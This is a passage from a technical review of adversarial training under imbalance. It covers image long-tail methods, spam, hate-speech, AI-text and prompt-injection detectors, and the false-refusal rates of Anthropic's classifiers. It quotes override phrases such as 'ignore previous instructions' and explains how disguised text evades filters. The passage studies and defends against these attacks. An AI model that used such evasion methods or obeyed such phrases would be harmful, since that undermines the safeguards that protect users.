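On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50, the correction raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.5%, but robust accuracy only from 28.2% to 30.6%. The corrected model recognised many more rare images, but attacks still made it misclassify most of the newly recognised ones.

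Wu and colleagues' own method, RoBal, widens the margins between classes and compares the model's internal representations by direction, ignoring length. It raised robust accuracy to 32.0%. Their tests also showed that a weaker attack can overstate robustness. Rescaling an already trained model's scores by class size seemed to raise robust accuracy from 29.3% to 39.1% under projected gradient descent, but under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, it stayed at 28.2%. The rescaling had made the gradients less useful to the attacker without making the model harder to fool.

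RoBal had a milder form of the same problem. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) multiplied RoBal's scores by ten while searching for attacks, and its robust accuracy fell from 38.5% to 33.5%. Their alternative, re-balancing adversarial training (REAT), reached 36.2%. Under AutoAttack the difference was much smaller, 32.1% against 31.1%.

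REAT is based on the observation that most attacked images are misclassified as common classes. After each pass through the data, it counts how many attacked images the model assigned to each class and reweights the attack's loss to spread them more evenly across classes. A separate penalty pushes the internal representations of rare classes away from those of other classes. It isn't clear why the reweighting should work as described, because multiplying an image's loss by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the gradient, and the standard attack search uses only the sign. The measured gain from reweighting alone was half a percentage point, about as large as the uncertainty in the results.

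### A balanced teacher and uneven attacks

Cho and colleagues use a second model to protect the rare classes. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a balanced dataset by repeating images from rare classes and dropping some from common ones.
2. Adversarially train a "teacher" on it.
3. Train the final model on all the original images, using the frequency correction and an extra term that pulls its outputs on attacked images toward the teacher's outputs on the clean versions.

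The teacher is poor overall but relatively good at the rare classes. On CIFAR-100, it reached 14.9% robust accuracy overall and 14.1% on the ten rarest classes. A model trained on all the images with the frequency correction reached 18.0% overall but 12.4% on the rarest classes. The final model did better than both, with 22.4% overall and 17.9% on the rarest classes.

The 20.3-point gain on CIFAR-10's rarest class reported in the paper's summary comes from comparing models at the end of training, when RoBal had fallen to 15.9% and the new method scored 36.2%. With the best saved version of each model, the scores were 33.1% and 36.9%. The test set has only 1,000 images of that class, so this 3.8-point gap could be chance, although RoBal's score may be inflated, which would make the true gap larger. The new method's more convincing advantage is that it kept its robustness to the end of training.

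Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, instead change the size of the attacks used in training. Their method, RobustLT, perturbs rare classes more and common classes less. If $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, and $P(y)$ is the share of training images in class $y$, the perturbation for that class is

$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}\;\varepsilon$$

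The average perturbation over the training images stays at the usual $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the method distributes it. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten classes at a ratio of 50, the largest class gets half the usual perturbation and the smallest gets about twice the usual. The perturbations start at zero and grow during training so the attacked images don't change too abruptly.

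This works for the same reason that attacking only the rare class helped in the one-dimensional example, because the threshold leaves more room for a class that moves further during training. In that example, however, with a nine-to-one class imbalance, no choice of perturbations brings the threshold back to the midpoint, though some bring it within 0.1.

On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, adding RobustLT to each of five methods, including standard adversarial training, RoBal and REAT, raised robust accuracy on the less common classes by 3 to 5 points. With standard adversarial training, it rose from 13.3% to 16.3%.

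### How much the remedies achieve

Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, compared several of these methods with a new one. Their method, CGRm, regularly attacks the model during training to see which wrong class each rare class gets mistaken for. It then widens the margin between those particular pairs. It also uses the frequency correction and RobustLT's uneven perturbations. The table gives robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, where "rarer classes" means the 80% of classes with the fewest training images:

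| Method | CIFAR-10, ratio 50: all classes | Rarer classes | CIFAR-100, ratio 10: all classes | Rarer classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 26.3% | 13.2% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| With RobustLT | 30.9% | 18.6% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| REAT | 31.4% | 21.9% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| RoBal | 33.5% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| With CGRm | 35.3% | 27.9% | 18.8% | 18.2% |

RoBal's scores may again be too high, but it also did well in a separate test with AutoAttack. On the rarer classes of CIFAR-10, it scored 24.5%, against 25.1% for CGRm and 17.8% for RobustLT. On CIFAR-100, it scored 17.7%, against 17.0% for CGRm. CGRm did much better when combined with a stronger form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's parameters as well as the images, reaching 30.6% on the rarer classes of CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues didn't try RoBal with this form of training.

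CGRm's robust accuracy on the rarer classes seems to depend mostly on the frequency correction. In a test with another form of adversarial training, removing the correction lowered that accuracy from 27.1% to 20.5%, while removing the margins between confused pairs lowered it only to 24.6%.

None of these corrections can replace missing examples. Cho and colleagues varied the imbalance on CIFAR-100 while keeping the largest class at 500 images. Their method reached 20.9% robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes when the rarest class had 100 images (a ratio of 5), but only 5.2% when it had 10 (a ratio of 50). *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) reports better robustness than earlier methods at a ratio of 100, partly from pushing the classes further apart, but the rare classes still have few examples.

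### Gaps between classes of equal size

Adversarial training can also produce uneven results on balanced data, because some classes are harder to defend. Wu and colleagues found that birds, cats and deer were much less robust than the other classes in the full CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured how adversarial training affects error rates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It raised the average error on clean images from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation of error rates across classes from 15.7 to 17.8 points. Under attack, the ordinary model had an average error of 94.1% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points, while the adversarially trained model had an average error of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The adversarially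 trained model had larger gaps between classes under attack because some classes had gained far more protection than others.

Their remedy adds labels for how an image has been altered, so that the model learns to separate the alteration from the object. This reduced the standard deviation on clean images to 16.8 and the average error under attack to 32.7%. That error is only six points above the method's error on clean images, which is surprisingly good. They tested only one attack, a gradient-based one, so the extra labels may have weakened the attack, much as rescaling did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

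### Hate speech

Hate-speech research has often treated imbalance and attacks as separate problems. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) lists the traditional remedies for imbalance as repeating rare examples, discarding common ones and penalising mistakes on the rare class more heavily. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) varied the share of hate speech in the training data and tested its detector on altered text, but in separate experiments.

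In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) attacked seven hate-speech detectors by introducing typos, changing word boundaries and adding innocuous words. Adversarial training helped, but it didn't fully stop the attacks. Even without attacks, the detectors did worst on a Twitter dataset in which only about 5% of the training examples were hate speech. Four models trained on it scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of each class found.

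The researchers blamed the poor results on the imbalance and a likely overlap between the classes. About 80% of the dataset's "ordinary" tweets were offensive without being hateful, so they may have used much of the same language as the hateful ones. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.85 on another dataset, although it had only 414 hateful tweets compared with 1,430 in the first. A shortage of hateful examples therefore can't explain the poor results by itself. In the one-dimensional example, imbalance and overlap each worsen the other's effects.

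### When human writing is the rare class

Human-written text can also be the rare class. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect AI-written text in RAID, the benchmark on which Ren and colleagues tested their adaptive detector. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The organisers report roughly 40 AI texts for each human one, although their counts of unaltered training texts give a ratio of 34 to 1.

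If the attacker disguises only the common class in the one-dimensional example, the best threshold shifts to $-1.23$, and the classifier wrongly assigns 22% of clean rare inputs to the common class, up from 7% after ordinary training. In an AI-text detector, these errors would wrongly flag people's own writing as AI-generated.

The competition's scoring hides this problem. For each kind of writing, the organisers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured how much AI text it caught. This removes any simple shift in the threshold that imbalance might have caused. It makes the detectors easier to compare, but someone using a detector in practice has to choose the threshold without seeing the test data.

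One team, Leidos, submitted versions with and without extra weight for under-represented classes. The table shows how much AI text each version caught:

| Leidos detector | No attack | Average over 11 attacks | Look-alike letters | Invisible spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI, unweighted | 99.1% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 78.8% |
| Human or AI, weighted | 99.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Several classes, unweighted | 99.2% | 97.6% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
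| Several classes, weighted | 99.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.7% |

Weighting improved the two-class detector by 1.5 points on average, mostly through gains on look-alike letters and invisible spaces. It left the average for the detector with several classes almost unchanged. If those classes were human writing and the 11 language models in RAID, no class was more than about four times as large as the human one, so there was less imbalance to correct. Each result comes from a single submission, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance in training. Weighting also can't teach a detector to recognise attacks that are absent from its training data.

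Other teams changed the data. USTC-BUPT added four copies of each human text with synonyms swapped in, and cut the AI texts to two for each human one. Its best detector caught 92.7% of attacked AI text. Pangram repeatedly found the AI texts that its detector got most wrong and retrained it on them along with their human counterparts. Pangram's detector caught 97.7%, level with the best Leidos detector.

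Many teams also collected more human writing, which adds variety that repeating or reweighting existing texts can't. They did so because the organisers had linked to the public sources behind the benchmark. The human texts in the test set came from the same sources, so some detectors may have trained on those texts, though the organisers thought this was unlikely to have affected the results.

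## What happens when attacks are rare in real traffic?

Giving attacks more weight during training doesn't make them more common in the messages a filter later receives. When nearly all messages are harmless, a filter that makes very few mistakes can still be wrong about most of what it flags.

### Precision depends on how common attacks are

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. Let $\pi$ be the share of attacks in the traffic, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of attacks that the filter catches, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Then

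$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

Precision is the fraction of flags that are correct. A balanced test can measure TPR and FPR, but the precision it measures applies only to traffic that is half attacks.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested a spam filter on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. After adversarial training, the filter caught 98.66% of the spam and wrongly flagged 0.82% of the legitimate messages. The table applies these rates to 100,000 messages. The study calculated precision for spam shares as low as 5%, and the last two rows and the last column come from the same formula.

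| Share of spam | Spam caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision | Precision before adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,330 | 410 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 19,732 | 656 | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 4,933 | 779 | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| 1% | 987 | 812 | 54.9% | 76.9% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 819 | 10.7% | 24.8% |

About half of a filter's flags are wrong when it catches nearly all attacks and its false-positive rate equals the share of attacks in traffic. For this filter, that happens when about 0.8% of traffic is spam.

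Adversarial training made the filter much better at catching disguised spam, but it also raised false alarms from 15 to 41 among the test's 5,000 legitimate messages. If 1% of messages were spam, this small increase would lower precision from 77% to 55%. The study also tried a group of three detectors that flags a message if any one of them does. This group missed only 0.52% of ordinary spam but flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, so its precision would be 64% if 5% of messages were spam.

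Text-message spam isn't that rare. The study cites figures from 13.4% of an older collection to 35% of all messages sent, and at those rates the adversarially trained filter's precision would be about 95% to 98%. The bottom rows matter more for attacks on language models. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that reached an F1 score of 0.988 on a roughly balanced test. They calculated that its precision would be 89% if one in ten inputs were attacks, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand, a rate they consider realistic.

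### Why harmless text gets flagged

These calculations assume that the false-positive rate stays the same in real traffic. The rate can rise sharply when harmless text resembles the attacks in the training data.

Suppose the phrase "ignore previous instructions" appears in 20% of training attacks and 0.1% of harmless training texts. In a balanced training set, 99.5% of texts with this phrase are attacks, so a detector learns to treat the phrase as almost certain evidence of an attack. In traffic with one attack per thousand inputs, only 17% of texts with the phrase would be attacks. On a security forum with the same attack rate, where 5% of harmless messages quote the phrase, only 0.4% would be attacks.

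Adding more attacks to the training data can strengthen such associations. The SMS study added misspelled and otherwise disguised spam but no legitimate messages with the same alterations. The filter may therefore have learned to treat typos as a sign of spam. That would explain the extra false alarms, but the study didn't test this.

Shire and Kim trained a detector, built on the small language model DeBERTa, on about 27,000 prompts, including paraphrased attacks and attacks disguised with look-alike or invisible characters. It wrongly blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. It also blocked 31.4% of a set of 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they mentioned topics such as security or system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chat model).

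A simpler detector, which adds up weights for individual words and word pairs, shows how this can happen. It counted "disregard", "system", "internal" and "hidden" as strong signs of an attack. It gave a 72% probability of attack to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Shire and Kim suspect that the DeBERTa detector relies on similar cues, but they didn't examine its internals.

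The researchers selected difficult prompts, so the 31.4% isn't an estimate of false alarms in ordinary use. But if such prompts made up even 5% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 1.2% to 2.7%. If attacks were 1% of all traffic, precision would then fall from about 45% to 27%. People asking about security would receive more than half of the false alarms.

A publicly available detector from ProtectAI blocked only 8.3% of the 872 prompts at its default setting, but it also caught fewer attacks, 86% compared with about 99% for the DeBERTa detector.

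### Hard negatives

The usual remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are harmless examples that look like attacks. Because these examples contain suspicious words but are labelled harmless, the detector has to learn what else distinguishes attacks from harmless text.

Shire and Kim wrote 419 hard negatives and added them to the training data. They tested the result on the public prompts and on 600 others they wrote to be as confusing as possible. The table shows the share of harmless prompts blocked, averaged over five training runs. DistilBERT is another small language model.

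| Detector | Researchers' prompts: before | After | Public prompts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style, but did little or nothing to reduce them on prompts from elsewhere. DistilBERT's seven-point improvement could be due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs. Using 419 hard negatives instead of 100 made no consistent difference on the public prompts, so adding more of the same kind probably wouldn't help. Hard negatives taken from public collections might help, but Shire and Kim didn't try them.

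Anthropic had better results with filters for its Claude chat models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) listed forbidden and permitted topics, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers to screen prompts and answers. For chemical weapons, forbidden topics included purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones included high-school chemistry. Adding the examples of permitted topics to a general pool of harmless text improved jailbreak detection by more than 40% at the same false-positive rate. A classifier that can tell homework from weapons-making gives homework lower scores, so engineers can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

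Hard negatives need correct labels too. Sharma and colleagues left out one set of automatically generated "harmless" prompts because many were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the training data noisier. But in preliminary tests, retraining on harmless topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked reduced false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold

Shire and Kim's standard procedure was to pick the threshold with the highest F1 on a roughly balanced set of examples. For the DeBERTa detector, the chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting points. F1 barely changed over that range, so it was little help in choosing a threshold. The procedure also did not account for how rare attacks are in real traffic.

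A better approach is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and work backwards:

1. Collect harmless inputs that resemble the expected traffic and that the detector hasn't trained on.
2. Score them all and sort the scores.
3. For a false-positive rate of 1%, set the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that 1% of the harmless inputs score above it.
4. Keep that threshold fixed and measure what share of attacks the detector catches.

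Rearranging the precision formula gives the false-positive rate needed for a precision of at least $P$:

$$\text{FPR}\;\le\;\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}$$

If one message in a thousand is an attack and the filter still catches 98.66% of attacks, it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to reach 50% precision and about 0.011% to reach 90%. The stricter target allows one false alarm in roughly 9,000 harmless messages, so a test with 5,000 harmless messages is too small to confirm it.

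The right target also depends on what happens to flagged inputs. The SMS study recommends keeping false positives low for bank alerts and one-time passwords, because a blocked code can lock someone out of an account. For channels that carry mostly marketing, it allows more false positives to catch more spam.

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only while harmless traffic resembles the prompts used to set it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three public detectors of prompt injections at the 99th percentile of their scores on 399 harmless prompts. (Only about four prompts scored above each threshold, so the thresholds are imprecise.) On harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to between 13% and 46%. The highest rate came from the ProtectAI detector that had blocked only 8.3% of Shire and Kim's public prompts.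 The two tests used different prompts and different thresholds (0.5 in Shire and Kim's test and 0.028 in Biswas's).

Resetting the threshold can't always fix this. The ProtectAI detector also flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables. When Biswas raised its threshold to bring that down to 1%, the share of harmful instructions it missed in such documents rose from 65% to 98%. Its scores for harmless and attacked documents overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, and none had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. In one training run, their DeBERTa detector gave almost a third of the harmless test prompts scores above 0.9, so these weren't borderline cases.

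### Detectors that are confident when wrong

Engineers often treat a detector's score as a probability. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the texts with a score of 0.1 are attacks. A standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts texts into bins by score and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average score in the bin, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of its texts that are attacks.

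This measure can look good simply because attacks are rare. If a detector gives $m$ attacks a score close to zero, they add at most about $m/N$ to the error, however dangerous they are. Biswas gives the example of Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, on 60 documents with hidden scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones. Its calibration error was low, at 0.062, but a useless detector that gave every document a score of zero would have an error of only 0.072, the share of attacks in the test. On the attacks alone, Prompt-Guard-2's scores were on average 0.907 below the correct score of 1.

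Biswas calls this severe miscalibration, but I think it is better to read the 0.907 as a measure of how low the attacks scored, because even a calibrated detector gives low scores to attacks it can't distinguish from harmless text. A detector can still catch low-scoring attacks if its threshold is low enough. Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of these attacks with a threshold of only 0.004.

The missed attacks are more worrying. The three detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack, but the average score of the missed attacks was always about 0.01 or less. Biswas acknowledges that the low thresholds partly explain this, since a missed attack must score below the threshold. Even so, most scored well below it.

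Sending only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss these attacks, because their scores look like those of safe text. Checking a random sample of accepted inputs would find some, but slowly. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the detector misses half, a reviewer has to read about 2,000 accepted inputs to find one.

### False refusals in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for several versions of its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues' prototype resisted thousands of hours of attempts to find a jailbreak that worked on nearly all forbidden questions, but it would have refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. They reduced the refusal rate by adding permitted topics, training on more data and resetting the thresholds. They chose the prompt and answer thresholds that together caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under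 fixed limits, such as 5% on a set of harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor. They set most thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chat model. They then ran the final system on a month of Claude's traffic from December 2025, without letting it block anything.

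| System | Forbidden topics | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% |
| 2025 improved version | Same | About 1.74% |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points added |
| 2026 rebuild of the older design | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.073% |
| 2026 final system | Same | 0.05% |

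Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the two rates cover different topics and use different units. The earlier rate is a share of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 refusals, while the new one is a share of individual queries. When they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement didn't come from the new design. The new design has a clearer advantage in computation, needing about a thirtieth as much extra computation as the older one.

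The system saves computation by working in two stages. A very small classifier reads the chat model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger one. The system then combines both scores and lets more than 99% of those exchanges continue. A high false-positive rate is acceptable in the small classifier because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

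The 0.05% refusal rate includes any correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals may be lower. It also doesn't measure precision, the share of refusals that are correct. A million queries would produce 500 refusals, and if only ten of the million were real attempts to get weapons information, precision would be at most 2%. Anthropic might reasonably accept that for weapons capable of mass casualties, but it would be a poor result for a spam filter.

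An average over all traffic also hides who gets refused. The 2025 chemical version wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a standard exam benchmark, but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. It blocked 3.4% of chemistry questions from ordinary users, on top of the 3.6% that the chat model had already refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the mistakes came from the smaller classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

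## Does training against one kind of text edit protect against others?

Chemists and security researchers set off false alarms because their harmless text resembles known attacks. Conversely, attackers evade detection by making an attack look unlike anything in the training data. To measure how well a defence handles unfamiliar attacks, researchers test it on held-out attacks, which they leave out of training. Robustness transfer is any protection against a held-out attack that comes from training on other attacks.

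### A spam filter trained on two kinds of edit

In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, the researchers disguised a tenth of the training spam in two ways, by inserting letters into common spam words and by adding invisible characters. They retrained a BERT-based filter on the original messages plus the disguised ones, then tested it on seven other edits as well. For comparison, they trained another filter on all nine edits. The table shows the share of disguised spam that each filter caught:

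| Edit | No adversarial training | Trained on two edits | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letters (one of the two) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (one of the two) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Spaces inside words | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar symbols, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
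| Replaced words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Hidden characters that reverse the display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

The researchers group spaces, deletions, letter swaps, similar symbols and replaced words in the same family of edits as inserted letters. On those five, the filter trained on two edits came within 2.3 percentage points of the filter trained on all nine, but on look-alike letters it was 19.8 points behind. They conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of edits, but that a large gap remains against edits that change the text's encoding.

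The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. Without adversarial training, the filter already caught 94% to 97% of the spam with those five edits, so training had little room to improve detection. The test used about 300 messages, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points is about one message.

The evidence for transfer to look-alike letters is stronger. The share of spam caught rose by 38 percentage points, the largest gain on any held-out edit, and closed two thirds of the gap to full training. On spaces inside words, the filter closed only half of a much smaller gap. But spammers will use whichever disguise works, and one in five spam messages with look-alike letters still got through, compared with one in 200 after full training.

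The test may also overstate how robust the retrained filters are, because the researchers generated the test attacks beforehand and didn't search for new edits that fool the retrained models. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, an adversarially trained BERT classifier correctly classified 94% of a set of old TextFooler attacks on IMDB reviews, all of which had fooled the undefended classifier. New TextFooler attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 66% of the time. On Yelp reviews, the retrained classifier got 87% of the old attacks right, but new attacks succeeded slightly more often than before adversarial training (57.9% against 55.9%).

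Some of the apparent transfer may also come from the classifier treating any garbled word as a sign of spam, since the training data included no disguised legitimate messages.

### Swapped tokens and inserted sentences

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* avoids the problem of old attacks by searching for new ones against every retrained model. It covers three kinds of model that score texts. A retriever finds passages that match a search query in a large collection, a reranker puts the retrieved passages in order, and a reward model scores a chat model's answers, often to train the chat model. For all three, an attack succeeds if a bad text outscores a good one, which is easy to check.

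Some of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage, or an answer that people rejected, until it comes out on top. They make simple changes to letters and words, or swap tokens using gradients as HotFlip does. The search keeps the 16 best versions after each edit and can make up to 512 edits in a row. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred answer, and succeeds if the score goes up at all. The table gives attack success rates:

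| Model and what it trained on | Simple edits | Gradient-chosen swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker: no attacks | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Reranker: simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Reranker: gradient-chosen swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Reranker: inserted content | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Reranker: combination | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| Reward model: no attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
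| Reward model: simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 1.8% |
| Reward model: gradient-chosen swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Reward model: inserted content | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.03% |
| Reward model: combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 0.03% |

The success rates are high because the attacker gets so many edits, so the number of edits needed is often more informative. For rerankers, training on gradient-chosen swaps raised the average number of edits that attack needed from 62 to 178, counting each failed attempt as 512. It also raised the average for simple edits from 122 to 202, so the protection carried over to that attack.

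This protection didn't carry over to inserted sentences. Rerankers trained on either kind of edit were, if anything, slightly easier to fool with an unrelated sentence. Training on inserted content almost eliminated that weakness, but it then took slightly fewer edits to fool the rerankers than before. The results for retrievers were much the same. Inserted sentences raised the retrievers' scores 31% of the time with no adversarial training, 30% after training on either kind of edit and 10% after training on inserted content.

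Reward models were a partial exception. Training them on inserted content raised the average number of simple edits an attack needed from 98 to 163, and the number of gradient-chosen swaps from 94 to 142. Training on perturbed embeddings helped less against both. The attacks still succeeded at least 85% of the time when allowed all 512 edits. One possible explanation for the partial protection is that an unrelated sentence and a garbled word both make an answer worse, so a reward model can learn from either to give low scores to junk text in general. A typo doesn't make a passage less relevant to a query, so a reranker has no similar general rule to learn.

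### Word swaps from different sources

Most early work tested an adversarially trained text model only against the attack used to train it. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* was one of the first broader tests, though it stayed within word substitution. Its attack, A2T, takes synonyms from word vectors that have been adjusted to place synonyms close together. The researchers trained BERT classifiers on A2T attacks and then ran four published attacks against them. TextFooler uses similar word vectors, BAE asks a language model to fill in a blank, and PWWS and PSO take their replacements from two databases of word meanings. Each cell shows the attack success rate before and after A2T training:

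| Attack | IMDB reviews | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

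Across two base models and two versions of the training attack, adversarial training lowered the attack success rate in 59 of 64 comparisons, but the gains were consistently large only on IMDB. On film-review sentences and SNLI, most were a few points or less. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have exposed real model errors, since a single swap often changes the right answer for a short text, as human checks of TextFooler and BAE showed.

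Part of the improvement may also come from training on more varied text, whether or not that text contains attacks. The researchers trained another classifier on a variant of A2T that takes its replacements from BERT. This lowered the original A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 34.5%. Training instead on random rewrites, in which a language model filled in masked words that were not chosen to fool a classifier, lowered it more, to 29.5%.

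Neither of the two studies in other languages properly isolates a held-out attack, so they add less than their titles suggest. *destroR* trained Bangla sentiment classifiers on paraphrases, on back-translations, or on every attack family together. TextFooler then succeeded 33.5%, 32.0% and 30.9% of the time, respectively, and BAE 56.2%, 54.8% and 51.7%. Training on every family worked best, but TextFooler and BAE were then no longer held out. The comparison also has no undefended models, so it can't show how much training on paraphrases helped against word swaps. Each result comes from a single training run.

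*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on six attacks before and after adversarial training. AraBERT, a model trained mainly on formal Arabic, improved from 14% to 52% accuracy on paraphrased text, but only from 2% to 23% on text with added diacritics (marks that indicate Arabic vowels) and from 0% to 21% on text with visually similar letters. The results don't separate attacks used in training from attacks left out, so they don't show whether training against one kind of edit protects against others. The starting model also mattered a lot. MARBERT, which had learned from tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts, scored 94% on text with added diacritics before any adversarial training, compared with AraBERT's 2%.

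### Training against an attacker that adapts

The best evidence for broad transfer comes from a detector of AI-written text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained a detector together with an attacker that tries to make AI text pass as human. The attacker sees only the detector's outputs, so it uses a separate model to guide its search:

1. It estimates how much each token matters to the verdict.
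2. It perturbs the embeddings of the most important tokens and looks up the likeliest replacements with the same part of speech.
3. It substitutes these one at a time until the detector calls the text human, then restores any original tokens it can without losing that result.
4. The attacker and the detector both update at every training step, so the attacks get harder as the detector improves.

The researchers tested the result on 16 attacks and compared it with other defences, including detectors trained on a fixed set of edited or paraphrased texts. These are some of the attack success rates:

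| Training | Mixed edits | Paraphrase | Typos added during generation | TextFooler | The method's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 34.7% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 72.3% | 96.6% |
| Fixed set of edits | 4.6% | 54.7% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Fixed set of paraphrases | 32.3% | 6.3% | 59.7% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Adapting attacker | 8.9% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 46.1% |

The middle two rows are a clear example of narrow protection. Training on edits defended against edits, training on paraphrases defended against paraphrases, and neither did much against TextFooler. The adapting attacker only replaces tokens, yet the detector trained with it resisted paraphrases and typos too. On the five published attacks that search for a text's weak points, the average success rate fell from 60% to under 6%. (The paper's summary gives the lead over the best earlier defence as 0.67 points, but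 that compares averages over different attacks. On the same attacks the lead was four to five points.)

Training against an adapting attacker seems to matter more than the type of edit. RADAR, an earlier detector in the comparison, was trained alongside a paraphrasing program that also adapted. TextFooler beat it 14% of the time, compared with 70% for the detector trained on fixed paraphrases. The detectors may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

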